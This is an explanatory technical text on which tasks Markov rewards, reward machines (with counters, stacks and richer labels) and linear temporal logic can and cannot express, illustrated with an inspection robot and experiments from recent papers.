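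3. Require the acceptable policies to tie. PP and PS tie only if y = z.
4. Require each neighbour to fall short by at least a margin ε. Given the tie, both requirements reduce to 5.26x + ε ≤ 5.26w.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible, keeping every reward between −1 and 1. Without such bounds, doubling the rewards would double ε and there would be no maximum. The answer is w = 1 and x = −1, with y and z both 0, say, and ε = 10.53.
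6. If ε is above zero, the rewards express the task. If the largest possible ε is zero, no Markov reward does.

For the either-or task, the acceptable policies are PS and SP and the neighbours are PP and SS. The tie requires 5.26(w − x) = 4.74(y − z). The margins require ε ≤ 4.74(z − y) and ε ≤ 5.26(w − x). The tie makes one of these upper limits the negative of the other, so ε cannot be positive and the procedure finds no suitable reward. To test range acceptance instead, the designer drops the tie and requires every acceptable policy to beat every neighbour.

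Checking the neighbours is enough because changing the action in one state at a time can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one without ever making it worse. The optimal policy is acceptable, so the last unacceptable policy in this sequence is a neighbour. The starting policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, which is already worse than every acceptable policy. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight that differ from it in one state.

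The running time is polynomial, so it grows manageably with the size of the input, but the input includes a list of every acceptable policy, which can be enormous. Ten states with four actions each give more than a million deterministic policies, and a large share of them may satisfy a demand such as "stay out of the stairwell". The designer must also know the transition probabilities, and the procedure does not cover policies that randomise. It also does not work efficiently for every kind of reward. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether rewards of only 0 and 1 can satisfy a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

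### How often rewards fail in small environments

In the same paper, Abel and colleagues used the procedure to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and tested each set under both equal and range acceptance.

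In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by an ordinary reward function. Range acceptance was possible more often than equal acceptance, and larger sets could be expressed less often. The clearest trend was that sets of very different policies were harder to express than sets of similar ones, as the either-or task suggests.

This is good evidence that failures are not confined to contrived examples, but it can't reliably tell us how often a real demand will fail, because people don't choose the policies they want at random. Abel and colleagues also caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

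The other experiment tested whether Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can learn from the rewards that the procedure produces. It used the textbook grid world with a goal and a fire, and the agent slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent had to steer at right angles to the way forward and rely on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy from the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it finished slightly short of a perfect match with an acceptable policy.

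The gap is unsurprising because the procedure built its reward from the two acceptable policies, while the usual reward wasn't based on them. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from such a reward, but not that the procedure would help a designer who couldn't already name the acceptable policies.

### The answer depends on the state description

The either-or task fails because the state records only the robot's location. Suppose the state also records the method used at the previous site, and the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it switches methods. PS and SP then receive 1 at every step after the first, for a return of 9, while PP and SS receive nothing. The building and the owner's wish have not changed. In the grid, "always move in the same direction" can be handled similarly, by recording the last direction of travel in the state and giving a negative reward for every turn.

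*Rewarding Behaviors* describes a similar case, in which a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it. If the state doesn't record past requests, no reward function on states can distinguish a requested delivery from an unrequested one. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) uses much the same example and warns that an agent that treats such a reward as Markov will behave suboptimally. A designer who knows the rule can add "request pending" to the state. If the rule is unknown to the agent, the 2019 paper gives algorithms that learn from experience what to add. A finite automaton can record whether a request is pending, but it can't keep an unlimited count, as *Reward Machines* (2020) points out.

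One objection is that the theorem is empty, because if the state can hold the robot's whole history, a reward can depend on anything the robot has ever done. On this view, the either-or task only shows that the environment was badly described. Abel and colleagues reply that they take the environment as fixed before the designer starts work. They add that a reward based on the full history may be a poor target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

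In practice the objection and the reply lead to the same advice. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, suggests using the procedure to detect when a state description is insufficient. If the procedure finds no reward, the designer should ask what fact about the past would separate good policies from bad ones. For the either-or task, storing that fact takes one extra bit of memory.

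Sometimes there is no such fact, as with the expected battery budget. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards also reproduces it.

### Demands about what is possible

Adding memory does not help with "always be able to return to the dock" either, because no record of the robot's moves shows whether the door at A locks. Skalse and Abate call such demands modal, after the distinction philosophers draw between facts about what happens and facts about what could or must happen. For example, it is a modal fact that nothing *can* travel faster than light, and an ordinary fact that nothing does.

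They formalise these demands with a modal reward R◇(s, a, τ), which may depend on the transition function τ as well as on the state and action. For the inspection robot, R◇ could be −1 for every step it begins in a place with no route back to the dock, and 0 otherwise. Their theorem has two parts:

- In any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the same policy ordering as the modal reward.
- No single ordinary reward gives the same ordering in all environments, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

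The first part holds because, once τ is fixed, R◇(s, a, τ) depends only on s and a, so it is already an ordinary reward. The second part is true by definition, because Skalse and Abate call a modal reward vacuous exactly when one ordinary reward matches it everywhere. The important question is therefore whether realistic demands are vacuous, and the one in the locking door example is not.

Suppose one robot stays in the dock forever and another goes to A and stays there. In a building where the door at A stays open, both can always get back to the dock, so both score 0. In a building where the door locks, the robot at A scores −9 and ranks lower. But each robot makes the same transitions in both buildings, so any ordinary reward gives it the same return in both, and can't make the robots tie in one building but not the other.

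Skalse and Abate conclude that rewards are "largely unable to capture modal tasks in a satisfactory way". They argue that constructing the right reward for each environment is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of it, whereas the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for unknown environments.

The complaint about the labour of listing every place with a route home is weak, because a computer with a map can find them all by searching backwards from the dock.

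The complaint about knowledge is stronger, but it also applies to modal rewards, because calculating them requires the transition function. A robot that has never tried the door at A doesn't know whether it locks, and the obvious way to find out is to walk in. With a modal objective, the learner has to know the map instead of the designer. That is still useful to a company that wants one objective for a thousand buildings.

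Ordinary demands can also fail to transfer between environments when rewards depend only on the state. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent that should press button 1 in one room and button 2 in the other. In one environment, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. In the other environment, the effects are swapped. A reward for being in the right room works in either environment, but the right room is different in each. Their proof doesn't cover rewards that depend on the action, and a penalty for pressing the wrong button works in both environments. The modal demand in the locking door example is harder to express because no Markov reward on the original states works, even one that depends on the action.

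A richer state does help. If the state includes a flag that reliably indicates whether there is a route back, an ordinary reward function can penalize the robot whenever the flag is off, in any building, though someone or something still has to compute the flag.

So whether Skalse and Abate are right depends on the designer's situation. An ordinary reward is enough for an owner with one mapped building, but a team that trains a robot in a simulator and sends it to unfamiliar buildings has good reason to want a modal objective. Skalse and Abate add that such a team may do better to keep the robot away from any state from which it could easily reach an unsafe one, not just from the unsafe states, since the simulator may understate the danger.

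Branching-time logic can state these demands directly because it describes the paths that could follow from each point. Linear temporal logic cannot, because its formulas apply to one trajectory at a time. In computation tree logic (CTL), the best-known branching-time logic, the owner's demand is "on every path, at every point, some path leads to the dock".

The designer must then decide which paths count. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a probabilistic version of this logic and evaluates formulas on the Markov chain of a fixed policy, which contains only the moves that policy makes. On that chain, a robot that always stays at A has no path to the dock, even when the door is open. To express what the owner meant, "some path" has to include any path the robot could take using the actions available in the building.

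## Adding memory with reward machines

The task "visit A, then B" requires a memory of whether the robot has been to A, which a reward machine provides. The machine runs alongside the environment and switches between reward functions when certain events happen.

### How a reward machine works

*Reward Machines* defines the machine by five parts:

- a finite set U of machine states;
- a start state u₀;
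- a set F of terminal states, which end the run (F is empty for a task that never ends);
- a transition rule δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the current labels and gives the next machine state;
- a reward rule δᵣ, which gives the reward function that applies in each machine state.

Labels are the events the designer cares about, such as "at A". A separate labelling function L(s, a, s′) lists the labels that hold for each transition in the environment, and the machine changes state only in response to that list. In a *simple* reward machine, the reward rule gives one number for each machine state and set of labels instead of a whole reward function. A simple machine is enough for "visit A, then B":

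| Machine state | Label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A not visited (start) | at A | A visited | 0 |
| A not visited | anything else | A not visited | 0 |
| A visited | at B | End | 1 |
| A visited | anything else | A visited | 0 |

Suppose one robot goes to A, returns to the dock and then goes to B. Another goes to B, returns to the dock and goes to B again, where it stays.

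| Step | First robot | Machine state afterwards | Reward | Second robot | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock to A | A visited | 0 | dock to B | A not visited | 0 |
| 1 | A to dock | A visited | 0 | B to dock | A not visited | 0 |
| 2 | dock to B | End | 1 | dock to B | A not visited | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the first robot's return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 and the second robot's is 0. At step 2 both robots make the same move, but only the first receives a reward.

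A robot that goes straight from A to B would get 0.9, so this objective also favours speed. An owner who cares only about the probability of success can drop the discount. The machine gives its reward at most once, so the total can't grow without limit, and its average is exactly the probability of success. (The either-or task needs three machine states, to record whether the robot last photographed, last scanned or has done neither yet.)

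### Combining the environment and the machine

Adding the machine state u to the environment state s gives a pair (s, u) that records everything the reward needs to know about the past. The pairs have ordinary transition probabilities:

P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward machine adds no randomness, because the labels determine its next state after each environment step. Each reward depends on a single transition between pairs of environment and machine states, so the pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process, and any policy on them has the same expected return as in the original problem. Q-learning and other standard algorithms therefore work without modification.

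A stationary policy on the pairs is usually a history-dependent policy in the building. The first robot above leaves the dock for A at one time and for B at another, which it could not do if it saw only its location. The agent therefore has to see the machine's state as well as receive the machine's rewards. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested this in a grid where an agent had to step on four letters in order. Agents that saw the machine's state learned the task within 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with an earlier framework, which gave rewards for the same specification but hid the state, did not learn it reliably.

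Adding a reward machine enlarges the state space, because the learner must track pairs of a place and a machine state. The inspection robot has four places and its machine has two states before the end, which makes eight pairs. A building with 1,000 places and a machine with 50 states make 50,000 pairs. Running several machines side by side multiplies their state counts, so ten machines with two states each have 1,024 combinations for every place.

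An agent that knows the machine can overcome much of this disadvantage. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines and an algorithm called Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). QRM keeps a separate table of action values for each machine state and updates all of them after every real step. Suppose the robot moves from the dock to B before visiting A and earns nothing. QRM can compute that the same move would have earned 1 in the state "A visited", and it updates that state's table too. This is sound because the machine state affects the reward but not how the robot moves.

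The 2018 paper compared QRM with hierarchical reinforcement learning, which learns a separate skill for each subtask. A skill such as "get coffee" may lead the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even when a slightly more distant one is next door to the office that ordered the coffee. QRM converges to an optimal policy when the tables are finite, while hierarchical methods may converge to a worse one. Experiments in two discrete domains showed this difference.

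In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) tested QRM on a modified 15-by-11 version of the 2018 office grid. In one task, the agent had to visit two offices in order and return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. QRM reached the highest possible score, while plain Q-learning, which used only the agent's location, scored poorly. In a continuous version of the office, a neural network that was given the last 100 states also did badly, although Krug and Neider expected 100 states to cover the whole task. Networks that used the reward machine did well, though not optimally. Learning from a short summary of the past seems to have been much easier than learning from the raw record.

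### What finite memory can distinguish

A reward machine treats two histories the same way from then on if they leave it in the same state. A machine with k states therefore sorts all possible histories into at most k groups. The groups that reward machines can form are the ones that regular expressions can describe. A regular expression is a pattern built by putting simpler patterns in sequence, choosing between them, or repeating one any number of times. For example, "visit A, then B" is the pattern "anything, at A, anything, at B".

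*Reward Machines* shows that a reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if and only if a finite set of regular expressions over transitions can make all the necessary distinctions between histories. A machine with one state can't distinguish between histories, so its reward is Markov. Three states are enough to reward every third visit to the dock. A machine can also enforce "at most five visits", since it only has to count to six.

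### From temporal formulas to machines

Writing out a machine by hand soon becomes tedious. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) lets a designer write a formula about a finite trajectory instead. Besides "not" and "and", it has two basic operators, which Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) define in *Do It for HER*:

- "Next φ" is true at a step if there is a following step and φ is true there.
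- "φ until ψ" is true at a step if ψ is true then or later, and φ is true at every step before that.

"Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not φ" never happens. "Visit A, then B" becomes "eventually (at A and eventually at B)".

We can turn such a formula into a machine by tracking what remains to be done. At the start, the whole formula remains. Once the robot reaches A, only "eventually at B" remains, and once it then reaches B, nothing remains. Each different remainder becomes a machine state, which gives the same machine we built by hand. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed reward machines as a normal form so that designers can write in whichever formal language suits the task, translate the result into a reward machine, and use the same learning algorithms.

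The designer still has to decide when to give the reward. "Never enter the stairwell" is true of the robot's history from the first step until it enters the stairwell. If the machine gives its reward as soon as the formula is true, the robot collects it at the first step and can then walk into the stairwell. For a formula like this, the machine should give the reward at the end of the run, if the formula is still true.

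Short formulas can also produce very large machines. "Inspect all ten sites, in any order" needs only ten short clauses, but the machine must track which sites the robot has inspected so far, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton can cause one exponential increase and making that automaton deterministic can cause another. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, say that such translations typically produce large automata and that these obscure the original task.

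### A task that needs unlimited counting

No reward machine can express the requirement that a delivery robot return exactly as many parcels as it took, for every possible number of parcels. The k + 1 histories in which the robot has taken 0, 1, 2, … or k parcels can't all lead to different states in a machine with only k states, so two of them, with i and j parcels, must end in the same state. If the robot now returns i parcels, the machine gives the same rewards in both cases, although the robot has done its job in only one of them.

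Real robots can carry only a limited number of parcels. If the van holds ten, a machine with eleven states is enough, one for each number of parcels outstanding, so I think a small van doesn't need a more powerful machine. Donnelly and colleagues accept that, for the equivalent task of observing event A some number of times and then event B equally often, a standard machine exists for each particular number, though none covers all numbers. The main reason to use a more powerful machine is then convenience, since it avoids having to write out a thousand nearly identical states.

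### Counters and stacks

Bester and colleagues (2024) added counters to reward machines and called the result counting reward automata. For the parcel task, the automaton adds one to a counter when the robot takes a parcel, subtracts one when it returns a parcel, and checks that the counter is zero at the end. The specification is now short and works for any number of parcels.

But a counter doesn't reduce what the agent has to learn. The best action may depend on the count, so the count must be part of the combined state. With up to 100 parcels, each machine state has 101 versions. If the count has no limit, the combined state space is infinite.

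Other extensions use numbers for different purposes. Numeric reward machines add quantitative reasoning to a language otherwise limited to yes-or-no events. In 2019, Jothimurugan and colleagues gave their automata numeric registers to record how nearly the agent had completed a subtask, so that it could earn partial credit.

Some tasks depend on the order of past events as well as their number. A rescue robot that must leave a building the way it came in needs to remember its whole route. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward machine a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. On the way in, the machine adds each move to the top of the stack. On the way out, it accepts only the reverse of the top move, removes that move and continues until the stack is empty.

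A machine with a stack can do more than a machine with a single counter. A machine with two or more counters can do even more, because it can simulate any computer.

| Memory | A task that needs it | Memory contents possible in n steps |
|---|---|---|
| k machine states | Visit A, then B | k |
| One counter | Return as many parcels as you took | n + 1 |
| One stack, with g symbols | Leave by the way you came | 1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ |
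| Two counters | Visit A some number of times, then B equally often, then the dock equally often | (n + 1)² |

The last column assumes that each step changes a counter by at most one or adds at most one symbol to the stack. The possible counter values or stack contents multiply the number of combined states. With four directions and a route of 20 steps, a stack can hold more than a trillion different sequences. Varricchione and colleagues show that for tasks that reverse an earlier sequence, as this one does, any counter machine also needs a number of counter values that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

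Showing the agent only the top k symbols of the stack reduces the burden. For the route home, one symbol is enough because it determines the next move. That leaves only five possibilities: the four directions and an empty stack. The machine still keeps the full route and uses it to give the correct rewards.

Varricchione and colleagues also offer a test for whether the agent needs to see only the top k symbols of the stack. They compute the value of every combined state with the full stack, up to a maximum stack size. If states that agree on the top k symbols always have the same value and the same best actions, the agent loses nothing by seeing only those symbols.

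The test is stricter than necessary. With a discount, a robot two moves from the exit is in a more valuable state than a robot ten moves away with the same top symbol, so the route task fails the test even though one symbol is enough. It would be sufficient for all states with the same top symbols to have at least one best action in common.

Their experiments show how much the smaller view helps an agent that has to find a treasure and retrace its route in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells.

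| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, top symbol visible | learned | learned | learned |
| Stack, all symbols visible | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, plain Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, updates for all counter values | failed | failed | failed |

The counter agents failed partly because of the set-up. The counter machine stored the route as a number in base four, and because each transition could add only a fixed amount, recording a move took exponentially many operations. Episodes also had a real-time limit, which Varricchione and colleagues think cut many of them short. A counter is a natural form of memory for another task, in which the agent had to observe C as often as it had observed A. On that task, the counter agent with the extra updates did about as well as the agent that saw the top of the stack, though its results varied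 more.

In another experiment, agents delivered packages to a sequence of locations on a 20 by 20 grid. Agents trained on four deliveries with a hierarchical algorithm eventually managed eight in testing. A finite machine written for four deliveries would have no states for the other four.

The last experiment tested the stack machine in a continuous environment. An agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then respond to their parities (odd or even) in reverse order. On the larger of two maps, an agent with the stack machine succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode. A recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember, never learned the task on that map.

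### Machines that store values

Donnelly and colleagues build reward machines from specifications in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which software engineers use to check the behaviour of running programs. An RML specification can store a value and use it later, as in "if the robot moves north by some distance y, its next move must be south by y". A finite machine would need a separate state for every possible y.

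The state of an RML machine is the part of the specification still to be satisfied, as with temporal formulas. If the robot has taken three parcels, the state might be "return three parcels". Since the number of parcels has no limit, there may be infinitely many states, and tabular Q-learning is then not guaranteed to converge. Giving the number to a neural network as input can speed up learning but does not restore the guarantee. RML can express everything a standard reward machine can, as well as tasks that need counting, but its exact expressive power is an open question.

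In the main experiment, the agent saw a number N from 1 to 10 and had to visit three letters in order, the last of them N times. The RML agent learned the task for every N, while counting reward automata failed whenever N was above 3. Donnelly and colleagues had built those automata to recognise only the numbers 1 to 3, so the failures are little evidence about the power of counters, but they do show that a language is inconvenient when each possible input needs its own rule. For N up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than a counter agent with plain Q-learning and more slowly than one that also updated the values for other counts.

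Donnelly and colleagues also compare the lengths of specifications. Suppose the agent must go to C if it has seen A fewer than M times, and to D otherwise. A standard reward machine needs M branches, while an RML specification needs only one comparison. They conclude that counting automata also need M branches, because they can only test whether a counter is zero. But if a transition may add any fixed number, as Varricchione and colleagues describe, the automaton can set its counter to M and count down, which takes a constant number of branches.

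### Richer labels

Every machine so far depends on a labelling function, which someone has to write for each environment. If the function has no label for a particular place, a simple reward machine can't give a reward for reaching it. Several recent variants keep the memory finite and improve the labels instead.

Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines read the environment state directly, so they work with ordinary environments, which supply no labels. Their transitions use conditions such as "5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6" instead of labels such as "in the office". They are no more powerful than a standard machine whose designer has already written a label for every condition, and in the experiments the two gave identical results from the same random seeds.

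Ardon and colleagues introduced first-order reward machines in 2025. These can express conditions about whole sets of objects, such as "every light is off", so they often need fewer states. Krug and Neider point out that the machines still require a labelling function and that the published tests cover only small, discrete environments.

Olivieri and colleagues bring similar conditions into temporal logic. For example, "park at A, then at B" can contain the formula (x − x_A)² + (y − y_A)² < r², which is true within a distance r of A. The full logic also allows comparisons between a quantity's current value and its value at the next step, but no algorithm can decide all questions about its formulas, so they leave out those comparisons. They replace each remaining condition with a letter, compile the result as an ordinary LTLf formula, and use an automatic solver to check which letters are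 true at each step. This fragment can express "the battery level never falls from one step to the next" only if the state also records the previous level.

Objectives like these give a reward only on success, so a learner may go a long time without one. To address this, Olivieri and colleagues combined updates for every machine state, as in QRM, with hindsight experience replay, which treats the point a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal. They ran four parking tasks 20 times each. On one of the hardest, only the combination learned a successful policy.

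Signal temporal logic adds time limits and a score for how strongly a formula holds. If the formula is "x > 5" and x is 7, the score is 2. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use such formulas to trigger a reward machine's transitions. However, a formula about the last hundred steps depends on history that the combined state of the environment and machine may not contain, so they recommend short time windows.

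They trained agents to fetch a key and open a door in grids of increasing size. In the 12 by 12 grid, agents with the reward machine averaged a reward of 0.979, against 0.197 for the same algorithm without it. Each average covers only five training runs, and the mean and spread of the lower score are consistent with one success and four complete failures. The plain algorithm did just as badly in the smallest grid, but in the next size up it matched the agents with the machine. The results therefore support a real advantage but give little evidence of how it grows with grid size.

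A cart-pole experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues shows that a reward machine can track the right events and still reward the wrong behaviour. The agent had to balance a pole on a cart while moving to region A and then to region B. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents kept collecting 2 per step without going on to B, and their rewards totalled around 800. The researchers then added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps, and all ten training runs reached about 3,000.

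An agent can also learn the reward machine. Krug and Neider's algorithm starts with a one-state machine as its guess. Whenever the guess predicts the wrong reward, the algorithm stores the trajectory and uses a solver to find the smallest machine that fits all the stored trajectories. In the office grid, it found a machine equivalent to the true one on every trajectory that could occur. In the continuous version, it placed some boundaries slightly wrong, for example at x = 4.99995 instead of 5, with little effect on performance. But the method needs an environment that already gives the right rewards, so it can only reveal the structure of an objective that someone has already written.

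## Stating conditions on endless behaviour with temporal logic

A reward machine can check a formula about a finite trajectory, which is enough for "visit A, then B", but "keep visiting both sites for ever" describes a trajectory that never ends. Linear temporal logic in its original form (LTL) can express such requirements. Computer scientists adopted it in the 1970s to describe programs that run at the same time, with requirements such as that two programs never use the same printer at once, or that every request is eventually answered.

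### The operators

A designer builds an LTL formula from basic propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "at A". Subramani and colleagues use the environment's transitions as propositions, so a formula can mention actions as well as places. The operators work as follows, with steps numbered from 0.

| Formula | Symbol | True at step t if |
|---|---|---|
| not φ | ¬φ | φ is false at t |
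| φ and ψ | φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at t |
| next φ | X φ | φ is true at t + 1 |
| φ until ψ | φ U ψ | ψ is true at t or some later step, and φ is true at every step from t until then |
| eventually φ | F φ | φ is true at t or some later step |
| always φ | G φ | φ is true at t and every later step |

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

Authors define "until" differently. By the table's definition, "stay in the dock until someone calls" is false if nobody ever calls. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, uses a weaker definition, by which the formula is also true if the robot stays in the dock forever. A designer who copies a formula from one tool to another should check which definition each tool uses.

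Three of the inspection robot's demands translate directly:

- *Visit A, then B*: eventually (at A and eventually at B).
- *Keep visiting both sites for ever*: (always eventually at A) and (always eventually at B).
- *Never enter the stairwell*: always not in the stairwell.

Trajectories that end in a loop are easy to check by hand, because they have only a few different futures.

| Trajectory | Visit A, then B | Keep visiting both | Never enter |
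|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, A, dock, B, repeated for ever | true | true | true |
| Dock, A, B, then dock for ever | true | false | true |
| Dock, B, then A for ever | false | false | true |
| Dock, A, B, then stairwell for ever | true | false | false |

On the trajectory that ends in the dock, "eventually at A" is true at steps 0 and 1, because the robot is at A at step 1. It is false from step 2 onwards, because the robot does not return to A, so "always eventually at A" is false on this trajectory.

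The order of the operators matters. "Eventually always at A" means that from some point on, the robot stays at A. The robot that ends up at A satisfies this, but the robot that makes endless rounds does not. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) points out that on a finite trajectory, "always eventually" and "eventually always" both describe only the last step, so the difference disappears.

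In standard terminology, "Never enter the stairwell" is a *safety* condition, which a single transition can break. "Visit A, then B" is a *reachability* condition, which a finite part of the trajectory can fulfil. "Keep visiting both sites" is a *recurrence* condition, which no finite part of the trajectory can fulfil or break.

A designer can often recognise a safety condition from its form. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, give a test for the finite version of the logic. The designer first moves every "not" inwards so that it applies only to basic propositions. If the resulting formula contains no "until", and so no "eventually", it is a safety condition. "Not eventually in the stairwell" passes because it becomes "always not in the stairwell".

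### Maximising the probability of success

An LTL objective ranks policies by their satisfaction probability, the probability that a policy's trajectory makes the formula true. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* lists periodic tasks, sequences of conditional tasks and "reach this while avoiding that" among the goals people write in LTL.

Temporal logic can also express the either-or task, in which the robot should photograph one site and scan the other. Subramani and colleagues use the condition that the robot must scan next whenever it photographs, and photograph next whenever it scans. The two acceptable policies satisfy this condition with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0.

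A formula that joins demands with "and" treats breaking one demand as just as bad as breaking another. Suppose the formula is "keep visiting both sites and never enter the stairwell", and the only route to the sites has a 90 per cent chance of sending the robot down the stairs. A robot that stays in the dock scores 0 because it never visits the sites. A robot that sets out scores 0.1, so setting out is the better choice under this objective. An owner who fears the stairwell more than idleness needs an objective that gives safety priority, and one long formula won't do that.

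### The jump at zero

Suppose the robot stands beside the stairwell. At each step it enters with probability a and otherwise stays where it is. The probability that it is still outside after n steps is (1 − a)ⁿ. This stays at 1 if a is 0, but shrinks towards 0 for any a above 0, so the robot then eventually enters with probability 1.

Now give the robot a reward of 1 for every step it begins outside the stairwell, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its expected return is

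1 + γ(1 − a) + γ²(1 − a)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − a)).

| a | Probability of never entering | Expected discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0 | about 91 |
| 0.01 | 0 | about 50 |

The satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0 as soon as a leaves zero, while the return slides down gradually.

No other Markov reward reproduces the jump. Take any reward with values between −c and c. A robot with a small a behaves exactly like a robot with a = 0 until it enters the stairwell, so their rewards at step t can differ only if it has entered by the end of that step. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − a)ᵗ⁺¹, and the rewards then differ by at most 2c. Adding up these differences, discounted, gives

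|J(a) − J(0)| ≤ 2ca/(1 − γ)².

The right-hand side goes to 0 as a goes to 0. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a one-in-a-million risk per step changes the return by at most 0.02.

A reward machine doesn't help, because its state depends only on what has happened so far. Until the robot enters the stairwell, the machine goes through the same states and gives the same rewards as it would for a = 0. Subramani and colleagues prove the result for reward machines, so it also holds for Markov rewards.

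The same thing happens in any finite environment. For a large enough n, discounting makes everything after the first n steps negligible. The probability of any sequence of n steps is a product of action and transition probabilities, so a tiny change in the policy changes that probability only slightly. The either-or task needed one extra bit of memory, but no finite amount of memory can make the expected discounted return jump.

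A discount factor closer to 1 makes the slope steeper. At 0.9999, a robot with a = 0.001 gets only 9 per cent of the maximum return. But for any fixed discount factor below 1, the robot still loses almost none of the return if a is small enough.

An owner may not want this jump in the score. At one step per second, a robot with a one-in-a-billion risk per step stays out of the stairwell for about 32 years on average. Under "never enter", it scores 0, the same as a robot that tosses a coin every second to decide whether to enter. If no motor is reliable enough to make a exactly 0, every policy in this example scores 0, and the formula can't be used to rank them.

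A time limit solves both problems. The robot with the one-in-a-billion risk has about a 73 per cent chance of staying out for ten years, and the coin-tosser has practically none. This probability changes continuously with a. The time limit gives up the demand about endless behaviour, but the owner may only ever have cared about ten years. Writing the limit in plain LTL would take about 315 million uses of "next", so in practice she would want a logic with a notation for time.

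### Limit-average reward

Limit-average reward makes the same jump as LTL. If the robot earns 1 for each step it begins outside the stairwell, its average over the first N steps is

(1 − (1 − a)ᴺ)/(aN) for a > 0.

For a = 0.001, the average is 0.63 over the first thousand steps and 0.001 over the first million, and it tends to 0 as the number of steps grows. For a = 0, the average is always 1.

The drawback of limit-average reward is that it ignores early events. Suppose one robot goes to A, then to B, and stays at B forever, while another goes straight to B and stays. Whatever rewards the designer picks, both robots have a long-run average equal to the reward for one step of staying at B. The formula "eventually at A" distinguishes the two robots, as does a Markov reward of 1 for arriving at A. Subramani and colleagues use an example with the same structure to prove that limit-average reward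 cannot express some orderings that both LTL and Markov rewards can.

Adding memory to the state fixes this. If the state records whether the robot has been to A, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every step after the visit. The average reward is then 1 if the robot ever reaches A and 0 if it never does, but it is still the same whether the robot takes a minute or a year to get there.

A long-run average is also a poor test of recurrence. A robot that visits A at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies "always eventually at A", but the share of time it spends there falls to 0.

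### Where true-or-false formulas run out

When the policy and environment are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, a formula divides policies into at most two classes, those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it cannot rank Park, Loiter and Shuttle in strict order. "Eventually at A" gives the same rank to a robot that arrives in two steps and one that takes two thousand. Adding a deadline can change which policies satisfy the formula, but there are still at most two classes.

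More scores are possible when chance is involved, but they measure how often the robot succeeds, not how well. For example, if the robot is equally likely to start in any of four rooms, a deterministic policy can score 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1.

LTL also cannot pick out every set of trajectories a designer might want. Suppose the robot must send a signal at every even step (0, 2, 4 and so on) and may signal or stay silent at odd steps. One attempt is "signal at step 0, and always follow a signal with silence and silence with a signal". This wrongly rejects a robot that signals at every step.

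Wolper proves that no LTL formula expresses the rule. Consider a robot that signals for i steps, stays silent for one, and then signals forever. It obeys the rule if i is odd and breaks it if i is even. But an LTL formula with n uses of "next" has the same truth value for every i greater than n. Each "next" moves the evaluation forward by one step, while "always", "eventually" and "until" don't count steps, so the formula can't distinguish a distant gap on an odd step from one on an even step.

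*On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives a more general version. If a trajectory repeats some block of steps before moving on, a formula of depth n cannot distinguish i repetitions from j when i and j are both greater than n. So no formula expresses "make an even number of rounds, then stop", unless something limits the number of rounds.

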